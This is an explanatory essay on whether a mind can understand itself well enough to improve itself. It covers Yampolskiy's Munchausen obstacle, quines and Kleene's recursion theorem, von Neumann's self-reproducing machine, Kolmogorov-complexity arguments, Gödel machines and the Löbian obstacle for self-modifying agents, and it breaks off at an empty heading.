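# Whether a mind can understand itself well enough to improve itself, and the comparison with editing one's own brain

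## The moving-target objection to self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself and thereby gets better at making further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers have argued ever since about whether such a process could start and how far it could go.

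The moving-target objection, one of the oldest objections to self-improvement, holds that a mind must understand itself before it can improve itself, yet every improvement leaves it with a more complicated self to understand. Proponents often add a thought experiment about the human brain. They argue that a person with perfect surgical control over every synapse (a junction through which one neuron influences another) would still not know which ones to change.

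The objection is appealing partly because past attempts at self-improvement failed. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of artificial intelligence as a field, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. Half a century later, *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reported that every learning program that researchers had hoped would improve itself indefinitely had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Many in the field had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

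### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

A good deal of the dispute depends on what counts as self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted self-changing software into three levels. (A seed AI, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase, is an AI designed from the start to understand and modify itself.)

Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own workings, whether or not it helps. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code to evade detection software without changing the underlying algorithm. Self-improvement requires that the system perform better afterwards, though its method of finding improvements may stay fixed. A genetic algorithm, for example, breeds variants of a solution and keeps those that score highest. It finds the easy gains early, and later gains are smaller.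 Yampolskiy's clearest example of this is a program that optimises other programs for speed. When run on its own code, it might gain 20% the first time and 3% the second, and after a few more rounds it gains nothing.

For recursive self-improvement, a system must also improve its ability to improve. On Yampolskiy's account, a system that buys extra memory does not meet this definition, but one that engineers a faster kind of memory might. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) still found no convincing one among deployed systems.

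Verdicts like these depend on what counts as the "self". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware can form the self-improvement loop together, without any one AI rewriting its own code. The loop's defining feature is that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The successor is whatever takes over at the end of each cycle, whether a rewritten program or a newly built one.

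### The premises

Stated in full, the moving-target objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To improve a mind, the improver must understand it.
2. Understanding a mind takes capacity, and the capacity required grows with the mind's complexity.
3. Each improvement makes the mind more complex.
4. Therefore a mind that improves itself will at some point cease to understand itself, and its self-improvement will stall.

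Yampolskiy gave the best-known version and named it the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He suggests two possibilities, without deriving either. The first is that the minimum complexity a system needs for recursive self-improvement may exceed what such a system can understand, just as a squirrel isn't intelligent enough to understand a squirrel's brain. The second is that a system might begin with full self-understanding and lose it as it grows, because understanding itself "may take exponentially more intelligence".

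The squirrel doesn't understand a rabbit's brain or a worm's either, so its failure to understand its own comes from a general lack of the relevant abilities and has nothing to do with looking inward. It also never had an understanding of itself to lose. If anything, comparing species counts against the second suggestion, because human brains are far more complex than squirrel brains, yet humans know a fair amount about how their own brains work and squirrels know nothing about theirs. Hall reports a similar argument that chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI. That too is evidence that some minds fall below a minimum level of ability, but it doesn't show what happens to minds above that level.

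The premises contain two claims that need separate treatment. One, the regress, is that no mind can hold a full model of itself. The other, the race, is that the target grows faster than the ability to understand it.

### The regress

A self-model is any representation a system holds of its own structure or behaviour. Yampolskiy argues that a complete self-model would use up all of the system's memory and leave no room to record what the model does. Adding memory doesn't help, because the new memory becomes part of the system that the model must cover. *Undecidability everywhere?* describes the same difficulty with prediction, where predicting oneself completely requires predicting oneself predicting oneself, and so on without end.

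The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) states this idea as a small theorem. If a process were aware of itself, that awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of the awareness too, and so on. A finite agent cannot complete this chain, so every agent has internal processes it is unaware of.

*Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a blog post consisting mostly of a conversation with the language model Claude, makes a recent version of the argument. It contrasts a programmer, who sees code from outside, with a system that would have to take the same outside view of itself. The conversation attributes the lack of such a view to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. This overextends the theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, including some about itself. It gives no reason to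 think a designer needs those truths.

A more basic problem with using the regress to predict a stall is that it doesn't depend on growth. No mind, small or large, can run a complete model of itself inside itself. If this prevented improvement, it would prevent the first improvement, so it cannot explain why a process that began well would later stall. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) holds, without contradiction, that a finite system's self-model always omits detail about its internal state and that intelligence can in principle keep increasing.

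A mind may need only a partial model of itself to improve itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes an agent that learns an approximate model of itself, much as it learns an approximate model of its surroundings, and uses the self-model to judge possible self-improvements. This avoids circularity because an agent with limited resources never attempts a complete model. However, *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* notes that a finite program can contain a full coded description of itself, so a self-model can be complete in that sense.

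### Four things "understand" can mean

Premise 1 sounds obvious partly because "understand" covers several abilities. At least four matter for self-improvement.

- Having a complete description: possessing every detail of the system, as a programmer possesses source code.
- Predicting behaviour: being able to tell what the system will do in a given situation.
- Explaining how a part works: knowing what the part contributes, and what would follow from altering it.
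- Knowing that a change is an improvement: being able to tell that the new version is better than the old.

A program can read all of its own code without being able to predict which edits will help. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program, built around a language model, that has full access to its own code and rewrites it while running. In 100 trials on a mathematics test, the program's performance fell at some point in 92% of them, and in 14% it finished worse than it had started. Most trials ended well because the program could score each version of itself and undo changes that lowered the score.

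Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction between structural self-description, a record of what a system consists of, and functional self-description, a model of how it handles inputs, makes mistakes and might improve. They conjecture that sustained recursive self-improvement without human help requires the functional kind, and that there is an "introspection threshold" below which gains taper off. They add that crossing the threshold would not guarantee steady gains. Their conjecture is a modern form of premise 1 in which "understand" means simulating and evaluating one's own operation.

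Explanation also comes in degrees. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that no apparatus of classification can explain anything more complex than itself. *but our brain can't understand the picture* (2020) quotes this line along with his conclusion that a mind explaining itself is a contradiction. His argument is the strictest form of premise 2, since it rules out full self-explanation from the start. But Hayek's readers commonly think his view leaves room for what *Beyond Complexity* (2011) calls "explanation of the principle". One can understand the kind of mechanism at work without being able to account for every particular, and engineers can accomplish a lot with that understanding.

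Improvement requires an evaluator, meaning anything that judges whether a changed system is better, such as a proof, a benchmark, a market or a person. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that an agent that is part of the world it acts on can improve itself because it consists of parts, and that the hard question is how it can be sure of changing itself only in ways that help. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that "proposals must encounter something they do not control." It counts a search through proposed changes as recursive self-improvement only when a criterion that tracks real capability sorts the changes and the gains feed back into finding and checking further ones.

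Evaluation is also difficult, for several reasons that Yampolskiy lists. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, and intelligence is presumably such a property. Designers can still test a particular program they wrote, but it may be unclear which version is better if one plays better chess and the other better poker. Yampolskiy calls this problem the "multidimensionality of optimization". A system designing a smarter successor must also test for intelligence above its own level, which Yampolskiy regarded as an unsolved problem in 2015.

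None of these troubles is a lack of self-understanding like the squirrel's. Evolution shows the difference. It explains nothing and has no description of its products beyond the genes, but survival and reproduction serve as its evaluator. Hall remarks that if growing complexity were enough to stop a search, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. But an improver that knows how a part works can try ten promising changes where one without that knowledge might have to try millions, so premise 1 is more plausible as a claim about speed than about possibility.

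### The race

Even if a mind must explain its own workings before it can improve them, the conclusion does not follow from premises 1 to 3. An improved mind has more to understand, but it is presumably also better at understanding. Self-improvement stalls only if that ability grows more slowly than the demand on it.

In a hypothetical example, a mind can initially understand systems up to 1.2 times as complex as itself. Each upgrade multiplies its complexity by 1.5 and its capacity to understand by 1.2. The mind fails to understand a system if its capacity divided by the system's complexity is below 1.

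| Upgrades made | Must grasp the whole | Must grasp one part, 1% of the whole | Must grasp the whole, but understanding grows 1.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 120 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 96 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 12.9 | 2.29 |
| 21 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 4.65 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 4.96 |

The objection applies to a mind that must understand the whole of itself at once, which fails after a single upgrade. If the mind can work on one part at a time, each 1% of the whole, it still understands the parts after 21 upgrades but not after the 22nd. By then it is about 7,500 times as complex as at the start and has 55 times its original capacity to understand, so a stall that late offers little reassurance. If understanding grows 1.6-fold per upgrade, the mind never stalls, even when it must understand everything at once.

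Part size and growth rate do different work in this calculation. Making the parts a hundred times smaller only stretches 21 upgrades to 42, because the ratio still shrinks by a fifth each time. Smaller parts postpone the failure, and only the growth rates can remove it. There is one exception. If the mind grows by adding more parts of the same size, instead of enlarging the parts it has, then each part gets easier to grasp with every upgrade. (Whether a mind divides into parts that one can improve separately is a further matter.)

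The objection is stronger if the required capacity rises faster than the table assumes. The table has it rising in proportion to complexity, whereas Yampolskiy wrote of "exponentially more intelligence". Suppose the requirement doubles with each added unit of complexity, and the mind starts at one unit with the same 20% margin. Then even a mind whose understanding grows 1.6-fold per upgrade fails after the third, when its ratio drops to 0.95. Any fixed rate of growth would eventually fall short, because the requirement rises by a larger factor with each upgrade. The objection therefore depends heavily on how the required capacity rises with complexity, and Yampolskiy gives no argument that it rises exponentially.

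Premise 3 is also questionable. Improvement sometimes simplifies, and Yampolskiy expects that systems near the upper limit of intelligence would shrink their own code to gain speed. The same paper reports a result by Matt Mahoney about sequences of programs in which each writes the next without outside input. The algorithmic complexity of the *n*th program, meaning the length of its shortest description, grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*, because the first program and the number *n* together determine the *n*th. A thousand rewrites therefore add only about ten bits. Yampolskiy reads this as a limit on how much such a system can learn, but it also means that the target barely moves by this measure. A program with a short description can still be hard to understand, since unpacking the description may take an immense amount of computing. Anyone who relies on premise 3 therefore has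 to say which kind of complexity they mean.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, built a formal model of a closely related race, between the help that AI gives to AI research and the rising difficulty of that research. The outcome depends on a ratio:

R = χa / σ

Here *a* is the strength with which a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the successor, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each gain leads to larger gains over successive development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1. In the basic model, more money, computing power or staff speeds up progress without moving R across 1, so fast progress alone does not show whether a field's R is above or below 1.

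In the model, when R is below 1, research continues at a pace set by its other inputs but doesn't compound. The moving-target objection is the stronger claim that research stalls. An R above 1 may not last, however. If a line of research has a ceiling, σ rises without limit and R falls back towards zero as the ceiling approaches, until a new idea moves the ceiling. The model has no separate term for self-understanding. Any effect it has comes through *a* and χ, as do the effects of tests, tools and human reviewers.

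The improver can also be a group of minds. Hall thought the scientific community was the best counterexample to the bootstrap fallacy, because there seems to be no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn, even though individual scientists have narrow memories and short careers.

Measurements of the race Yampolskiy described are harder to find than models of it. Yin and colleagues repeat the Munchausen worry about their own program, warning that it might begin with complete access to itself but stop understanding itself as it grows. They add that the point at which this would happen "has not been thoroughly explored."

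## A program that contains its own description

The regress is easiest to test on a computer program, because a program's source code is a complete description of it. If the regress ruled out complete self-description, no program could print its own source code.

A program can print any text placed between quotation marks, but it can't print its own text by quoting the whole program. The print command and the quotation marks are part of the program too, so the quoted text would have to include them, then a quotation of that quotation, and so on without end. Opening the file that holds the code and printing its contents doesn't count, because under the usual rules, which *Quine Programs* sets out, the program must compute its own text.

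### One text, used twice

Programs that print themselves exist all the same. Douglas Hofstadter named them quines, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Here is an example in the programming language Python, modelled on one in *Universality and quines*:

```
code = ['print("code =", code)', 'for row in code: print(row)']
print("code =", code)
for row in code: print(row)
```

The programmer first writes lines 2 and 3, which do the printing, and then writes line 1, which stores the text of those two lines in a list called *code*. The list doesn't contain line 1 itself.

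When the program runs, line 2 prints "code =" followed by the list, including its quotation marks, which reproduces line 1. Line 3 then prints the items in the list without their quotation marks, which reproduces lines 2 and 3. The program uses the same text twice, first as data to display and then as instructions to write out. The list doesn't need to contain a copy of itself, because line 2 rebuilds line 1 from it, and this avoids the regress.

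### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a far more general result, now known as the second recursion theorem. For any computable task that takes the text of a program and some further input, the theorem guarantees that some program performs the task on its own text.

In symbols, let φ<sub>z</sub>(x) be the output of program *z* on input *x*, and let *f*(p, x) be the result of the task for program text *p* and input *x*. For every computable *f* there is a program *z* such that, for every *x*,

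φ<sub>z</sub>(x) = f(z, x)

*Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) gives a one-line proof. Let S(p, q) be the program that results from fixing *q* as the first input of the two-input program *p*. Choose a program *e* that, given *t* and *x*, computes f(S(t, t), x). Now let z = S(e, e). On input *x*, *z* runs *e* on inputs *e* and *x*, which computes f(S(e, e), x), and that is f(z, x). As in a quine, the text of *e* appears twice, once as the program that runs and once as the data it runs on.

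If *f* returns the program text, *z* is a quine. With other choices of *f*, a program can count the characters in its own code, pick out its own text among others, simulate itself or print an altered copy. Fenner (2024) points out in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* that the program spends the first part of its run constructing its description, rather than starting with it. Fenner also proves a version for pairs of programs, in which each can use the full text of both. A program and its successor could therefore each have a complete description of the other.

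Fenner sees the theorem as an answer to the old complaint that machines can't act like people because they aren't self-aware. This overstates what the theorem shows, because a program can describe itself perfectly without understanding anything, as the 80-character C quine in the notes does. The theorem does show that a complete self-description need not go on for ever.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

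The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a physical counterpart, a machine that builds a copy of itself from loose parts. He described it in lectures in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple components, such as girders, muscles, switches and devices for welding and cutting. It consists of:

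- a constructor, which reads the description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes;
- a copier, which turns one description into two without interpreting it;
- a controller, which switches the constructor and copier on in the right order;
- a tape, which carries a description.

The controller first has the copier duplicate the description. It then has the constructor build the described machine from one copy. Finally, it attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, the new machine is a replica of the old one, with its own tape.

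The tape serves the same purpose as the list in the quine. The constructor follows it as instructions and the copier duplicates it as data, so the tape needn't contain a description of itself. Von Neumann stressed that this isn't circular, because he had specified all three components to work for any machine before he gave them their own description.

He wanted the design to resolve a puzzle. Organisms reproduce, and over evolutionary time simple ones have given rise to elaborate ones. Yet it seems that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes. Nothing is more complicated than itself, so it would seem, as the course notes *The Recursion Theorem* put it, that no machine could produce itself.

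Von Neumann's answer was that machines above a critical size can make machines as complex as themselves or more so, and that this process "can become explosive". Machines with fewer parts can make only machines simpler than themselves. He called complexity "complication" and used the word to mean the difficulty of what a machine can do, not the intricacy of its construction. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate and no way of measuring complication.

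The design proves that a machine can make its equal, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a machine can make something more complex than itself. If the tape describes the three components plus an extra device, D, the machine will build something with more parts than it has, but only because somebody designed D and wrote it on the tape. Without a designer, novelty has to come from random changes to the tape. Von Neumann noted that a change in the description of D passes to later generations, while a change in the description of the other components usually leaves the offspring sterile. Evolution proceeds this way, without self-understanding.

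The critical size is a barrier at low complexity, whereas the moving-target objection depends on a barrier at higher complexity. Von Neumann saw a similar minimum in Alan Turing's work on universal machines. Once a machine is complex enough to be universal, it can imitate any other machine, however complicated, given long enough instructions. Zhang and colleagues modelled their conjectured "introspection threshold" on von Neumann's critical size.

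### What a self-description leaves out

A program with a complete description of itself may still have no way to work out what it will do. The proof is a diagonal argument, which turns a supposed predictor against itself. Suppose a procedure could take the source code of any program and correctly report whether that program will print 1. By the recursion theorem, there is a program R that does the following:

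1. It constructs its own source code.
2. It runs the predictor on that code.
3. It prints 0 if the prediction is that R will print 1, and prints 1 otherwise.

Whatever the predictor reports about R is wrong, and if it never reports anything, it has also failed. Fenner uses an argument of this form to prove Turing's result that no general procedure can determine whether a program will accept a given input.

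Without a predictor, R might try to find its own output by first running its own code. But that code also begins by running its own code, which creates a real infinite regress, so R never prints anything.

A general predictor can't be faster than the program it predicts, either. Suppose a predictor takes a program and a limit of T steps, and reports within T/2 steps what the program will print by that limit. For a large enough T, a program like R can run this predictor on its own code and still have time to print the opposite, which makes the prediction wrong. Running the program for all T steps gives the right answer but saves no time.

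Many programs have shortcuts. One that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time needs about a million additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total at once. Yampolskiy writes that an agent "cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first". This is true of only some computations, and finding a shortcut for a slow one is itself an improvement. A program can also prove facts about particular rewrites of its own code, as in a design called the Gödel machine.

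A program also can't always tell how much room it has to improve. Fenner proves that no procedure can turn every program into the shortest program that does the same job. If one could, running it on every program in turn would yield an endless list of shortest programs. A program could then construct its own code, search the list for a program longer than itself, and run that. It would do the longer program's job with less code, so the longer program could not have been the shortest. A self-improving program may still shorten its code, but it has no general way to tell when it has reached the minimum.

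Describing what a simple machine does is easier than building it, but von Neumann suspected that the reverse is true of very complicated machines. His example was vision. People recognise triangles that have curved sides, are shaded in or have only their corners drawn, and a verbal description of this ability gets longer as it covers more such cases. The shortest description might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

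If this held in general, it would strongly support premise 2, that understanding a mind takes more capacity as the mind grows. Von Neumann attributed the idea to a theorem of Gödel's. Burks couldn't identify the theorem, so he wrote to Gödel, who could only guess what von Neumann had meant. Gödel replied that describing what a mechanism does may require more abstract concepts than describing the mechanism itself, but that this implies nothing about how many symbols the description needs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that more complex minds need ever longer explanations.

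### How much memory a self-model takes

Yampolskiy claims that a system needs 100% of its memory to model itself. This is right about one kind of self-model, an exact record of everything in the memory. A memory of *n* bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible states, and distinguishing all of them takes *n* bits, so the record can be as large as the memory. It may be much smaller if the contents are repetitive.

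A program's source code usually takes up much less space than the memory of the computer it runs on. On a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, a one-megabyte program can store its source code in less than a ten-thousandth of the total. It can also simulate itself. If it needs one gigabyte to work on a test problem, it can run an altered copy of itself in a second gigabyte and still have plenty of room to record how well the copy performs. The copy doesn't have to contain another copy. Yampolskiy's regress arises only if the program has to model everything in its memory, including the model.

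In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) estimates that human genes contain roughly 10<sup>7</sup> bits of information, and that the brain they produce can learn roughly 10<sup>9</sup> bits, which it stores in 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. A person could therefore memorise the genetic recipe for a brain using 1% of their capacity, but could never memorise the state of every synapse. Mahoney infers that people are "not cognitively limited from understanding our own code", but the figures show only that the code would fit in a person's memory. As Yampolskiy remarks, people have access to their DNA and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

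### Whether a program can write a more complex one

Mahoney's post also lists arguments against recursive self-improvement. One is that no program can output a program with greater algorithmic complexity than its own. The algorithmic complexity of a text, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

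Suppose program *p* takes no input and prints program *q*. Then anyone who has a description of *p* also has a description of *q*, namely "run *p*". It follows that

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

where *c* is a small constant that covers the instruction to run *p*. Mahoney's statement is therefore correct, apart from the constant.

The Twitter user @atroyn used this to argue that recursive self-improvement is impossible. @atroyn defined intelligence as the ability to predict the world, assumed that a better predictor must be more complex, and concluded that no program can write a better predictor than itself. The blog post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* rejects the assumption, because a program that makes many haphazard mistakes can be far more complex than one that follows a single correct rule. One reader of the post gives the example of predicting the path of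 a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that uses the equation of a parabola is shorter and predicts better than one that stores a hundred observed positions and draws straight lines between them.

Another reader suggests that @atroyn may have meant to start from the shortest program that achieves a given accuracy, in which case a more accurate program could not be shorter. But the first self-improving program would probably be far from the shortest of its kind, because people would have written it.

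Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. If its random choices come from a fixed seed, AlphaZero after one game has almost the same complexity as AlphaZero after a hypothetical 10<sup>20</sup> games, because the same source code generates both and only the number of games differs. Yet the more experienced version would play much better in a match with ordinary time limits.

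The same point applies to Mahoney's O(log *n*) bound, under which programs that write one another without outside input barely gain in complexity. The bound still allows each program to outperform the one before. Mahoney defined a recursively self-improving program as the start of an endless sequence in which each program writes a successor that does better at a fixed goal. In *A model of RSI* (2008), a later message to the same mailing list, he announced that he had written a "rather trivial" program of this kind.

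A self-improving program can be trivial. Consider one whose goal is to print large numbers. Version *k* prints the number *k* + *t* when it has *t* seconds to run, and it also writes version *k* + 1. Each version prints a larger number than the last in the same time, though only the value of *k* changes in the code. Nobody would call this an intelligence explosion, but the program's performance rises without limit while its complexity barely increases.

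The complexity argument is still partly right, because a program can't gain information about the world just by rewriting itself. If someone flips a coin and hides it, no amount of rewriting will reveal how it landed. The bound therefore applies to a system with no input, but one that reads, measures and experiments can keep adding to its complexity.

Even without new data, a system can draw new conclusions from what it already has. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and a short program could in principle list every theorem that follows from them. In that sense the theorems add almost no complexity to the axioms, but a mathematician who has proved some of them can do more than one who has only read the axioms.

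### Whether a system could already do what its successor does

Yampolskiy also offers a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, but rewrites itself into a version that can. Then the original program solved the problem, with the rewriting as one of its steps, which contradicts the assumption. So no program can gain the ability to solve a new problem by rewriting itself. Mahoney's list includes the same idea, that an agent able to reliably produce a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart".

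The meaning of "can't solve" changes during the proof. Suppose a program has one day to solve a puzzle with 10<sup>12</sup> possible answers, and it checks a million answers per second. Checking them all would take more than eleven days. If the program first spends an hour writing a new version that rules out all but one answer in a million, the new version finishes in a second.

Whether the original program could solve the puzzle in a day depends on whether rewriting itself counts as part of solving the puzzle. If it does, the program could, so the assumption at the start of the proof was false. If it doesn't, the original program couldn't, but its successor can, and there is no contradiction. Either way, the rewrite was worthwhile, and the next puzzle of the same kind will take one second.

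With unlimited time and memory, the original program could simulate its successor and get the same answers, so the proof is reasonable in that setting. But real systems have limited time and memory, and Yampolskiy's own definition of improvement, earlier in the same paper, includes solving the same problems faster or with less memory.

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) formally defines one class of recursively self-improving systems and shows that computable, efficient examples exist in a restricted version of it. In Wang's simulations, running time grew with the logarithm of the number of search candidates, so squaring that number would only about double the time. The restricted version is far from a general-purpose mind, but it shows that recursive self-improvement, as Wang defines it, involves no contradiction.

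## The Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite helps

The strictest rule for a self-improving program is to make no change until it has proved that the change will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that follows this rule. The design is mathematical, not a working product, but it defines precisely what a program would have to know about itself to improve itself with certainty.

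### How the design works

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its running time. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and it can be any existing learning method, good or bad. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
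- the machine's own initial code, in full;
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it responds to the machine;
- rewards, and the costs of computing and acting;
- the utility function, which is the quantity to maximise;
- the standard rules of arithmetic and probability.

The machine can have its own code among its axioms without a regress, for the same reason that a quine can print itself. The usual utility function is the total reward the machine can expect between the present step, *t*, and the end of its life, *T*:

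u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step and E means the expected value.

The searcher produces candidate rewrites, each with a proof about it. A candidate may change any of the software, including the searcher and the axioms. The machine runs it only if the proof ends in a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch at time t<sub>1</sub>) > u(do not switch at time t<sub>1</sub>)

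The theorem refers to a particular time, t<sub>1</sub>, because the machine's situation changes while it checks the proof. A checking routine confirms that t<sub>1</sub> has not yet passed, sets one bit of memory (the "switchbit") to 1, waits for t<sub>1</sub> to pass and transfers control to the candidate.

If the machine doesn't make the rewrite, it keeps running its present code, which includes the search for better rewrites. The target theorem therefore compares making this rewrite now with everything the searcher might find later. From this Schmidhuber derives a global optimality theorem, under which any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for an alternative, provided the axioms are consistent.

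"Optimal" here is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the original search method, so a far better program may exist that the search would never have reached. The axioms must also be true, not just consistent. If a robot's axioms falsely implied that driving off a cliff would earn a large reward, the robot could prove that it should rewrite itself to do so.

### A rewrite with an easy proof

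In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine earns the most by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose the machine lives for 1,000,000 steps, each press takes one step and earns one point, and the set-up lasts until step 900,000. At step 10,000 the machine has a candidate rewrite that abandons the set-up and presses the lever from then on. Installing it takes 100 steps.

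If the machine switches, it presses from step 10,100 onwards and earns 989,900 points. If it never rewrites itself, it earns 100,000. It might find a different rewrite later, but suppose the searcher's code shows that another proof would take at least 1,000 steps. Then no later rewrite could start pressing before step 11,000, so the machine can earn at most 989,000 points by waiting. That is less than 989,900, so the target theorem holds and the machine switches.

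The proof requires only an upper limit on the reward from waiting, not an explanation of the set-up's purpose or a prediction of what the searcher would have found.

Schmidhuber's other example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. He suggests that this may also be easy to prove worthwhile, since making the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. But saving time is an improvement only if the machine uses the time well. The Gödel machine would use it to find more proofs and make more rewrites, so proving that the speedup helps requires some assurance that those later rewrites, which the machine can't foresee, will be good.

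### Approving a mind without predicting it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, calls this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) defines it as an agent's reliable reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. Such reasoning has to be abstract, because an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

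Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they were justified in believing that its moves would tend to win, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game.

Knowing that a change is good therefore doesn't require predicting what the changed mind will do. Deep Blue's programmers could tell that a change was good without being able to predict the machine's moves. This makes the moving-target objection much weaker, since a successor can become steadily harder to predict while the reason for trusting it stays the same.

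In formal work, this means that an agent should prove that every action its successor takes is good, without having to examine the actions one by one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people face the same task when they try to build an AI system they can trust to help with their goals.

### Löb's theorem

If the successor is also a machine that acts only on proofs, there seems to be a simple argument for approving it:

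1. The successor takes an action only if it has proved that the action is good.
2. Whatever the successor's formal system proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is good.

A person who trusts the formal system can accept this argument, but an agent that reasons in the same system can't, because it can't prove step 2. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

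Let *T* be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, let φ be any statement, and let □φ mean "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves (□φ → φ), then *T* proves φ.

In other words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves that implication, and add "φ is false" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that *T* doesn't prove φ. It can also prove that if *T* doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" creates no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent, which means that *T* proves φ.

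Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, applied Löb's theorem to a self-modifying agent. Their agent has a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggested action only with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. Suppose the agent considers building a successor with the same design and the same formal system. The simple argument for approving the successor requires the agent to prove that any action that is provably at least as good as the default really is at least as good. By Löb's theorem, it could prove this only if it could also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default. The default would then be the worst option available, which is absurd because the designers chose it for its safety.

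The agent requires a proof that a rewrite would help. Without one, it stays as it is, even though it has found nothing wrong with its successor.

Fallenstein and Soares show that Gödel machines run into the same obstacle and a further one. A Gödel machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that its unmodified self would later derive a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the unmodified machine might then happen to approve the best possible rewrite. The machine therefore struggles to prove that switching now is strictly better than waiting.

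Neither difficulty arises in the lever example, because the new program makes no further use of proofs, and even in the best case a later rewrite would start pressing the lever too late. Löb's theorem blocks the natural argument for a large class of rewrites, including many that leave a proof searcher running, but some rewrites have proofs that don't depend on that argument.

### Successors that trust less

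Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 paper on tiling agents, which build successors like themselves. One remedy they discuss is a series of formal systems. Let T<sub>0</sub> be standard set theory, let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus axioms that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>7</sub> can prove that T<sub>6</sub> is trustworthy, so it can approve a successor that uses T<sub>6</sub>. That successor can approve one that uses T<sub>5</sub>. After seven rewrites the agent is using T<sub>0</sub>, and it can't justify an eighth in this way.

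Self-improvement does stall here for lack of self-knowledge, but the cause differs from the one in the moving-target objection, which is that successors become too complicated to understand. Here the obstacle is just as great for a successor identical to the agent, and no amount of extra intelligence removes it. The designers can postpone the stall as long as they like by starting on a higher rung.

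Other remedies avoid the descent. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and the strength of the agents' reasoning never falls below a set level. The paper also proposes letting a successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

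Fallenstein and Soares describe another infinite sequence of formal systems, in which each system proves that the next is trustworthy about statements of a limited form. These are statements that a checkable condition, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world", holds for every *t*. An agent that discounts future rewards can express its target theorem in this form and so justify an unlimited series of rewrites. They still regarded the general problem as open.

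### The procrastination paradox

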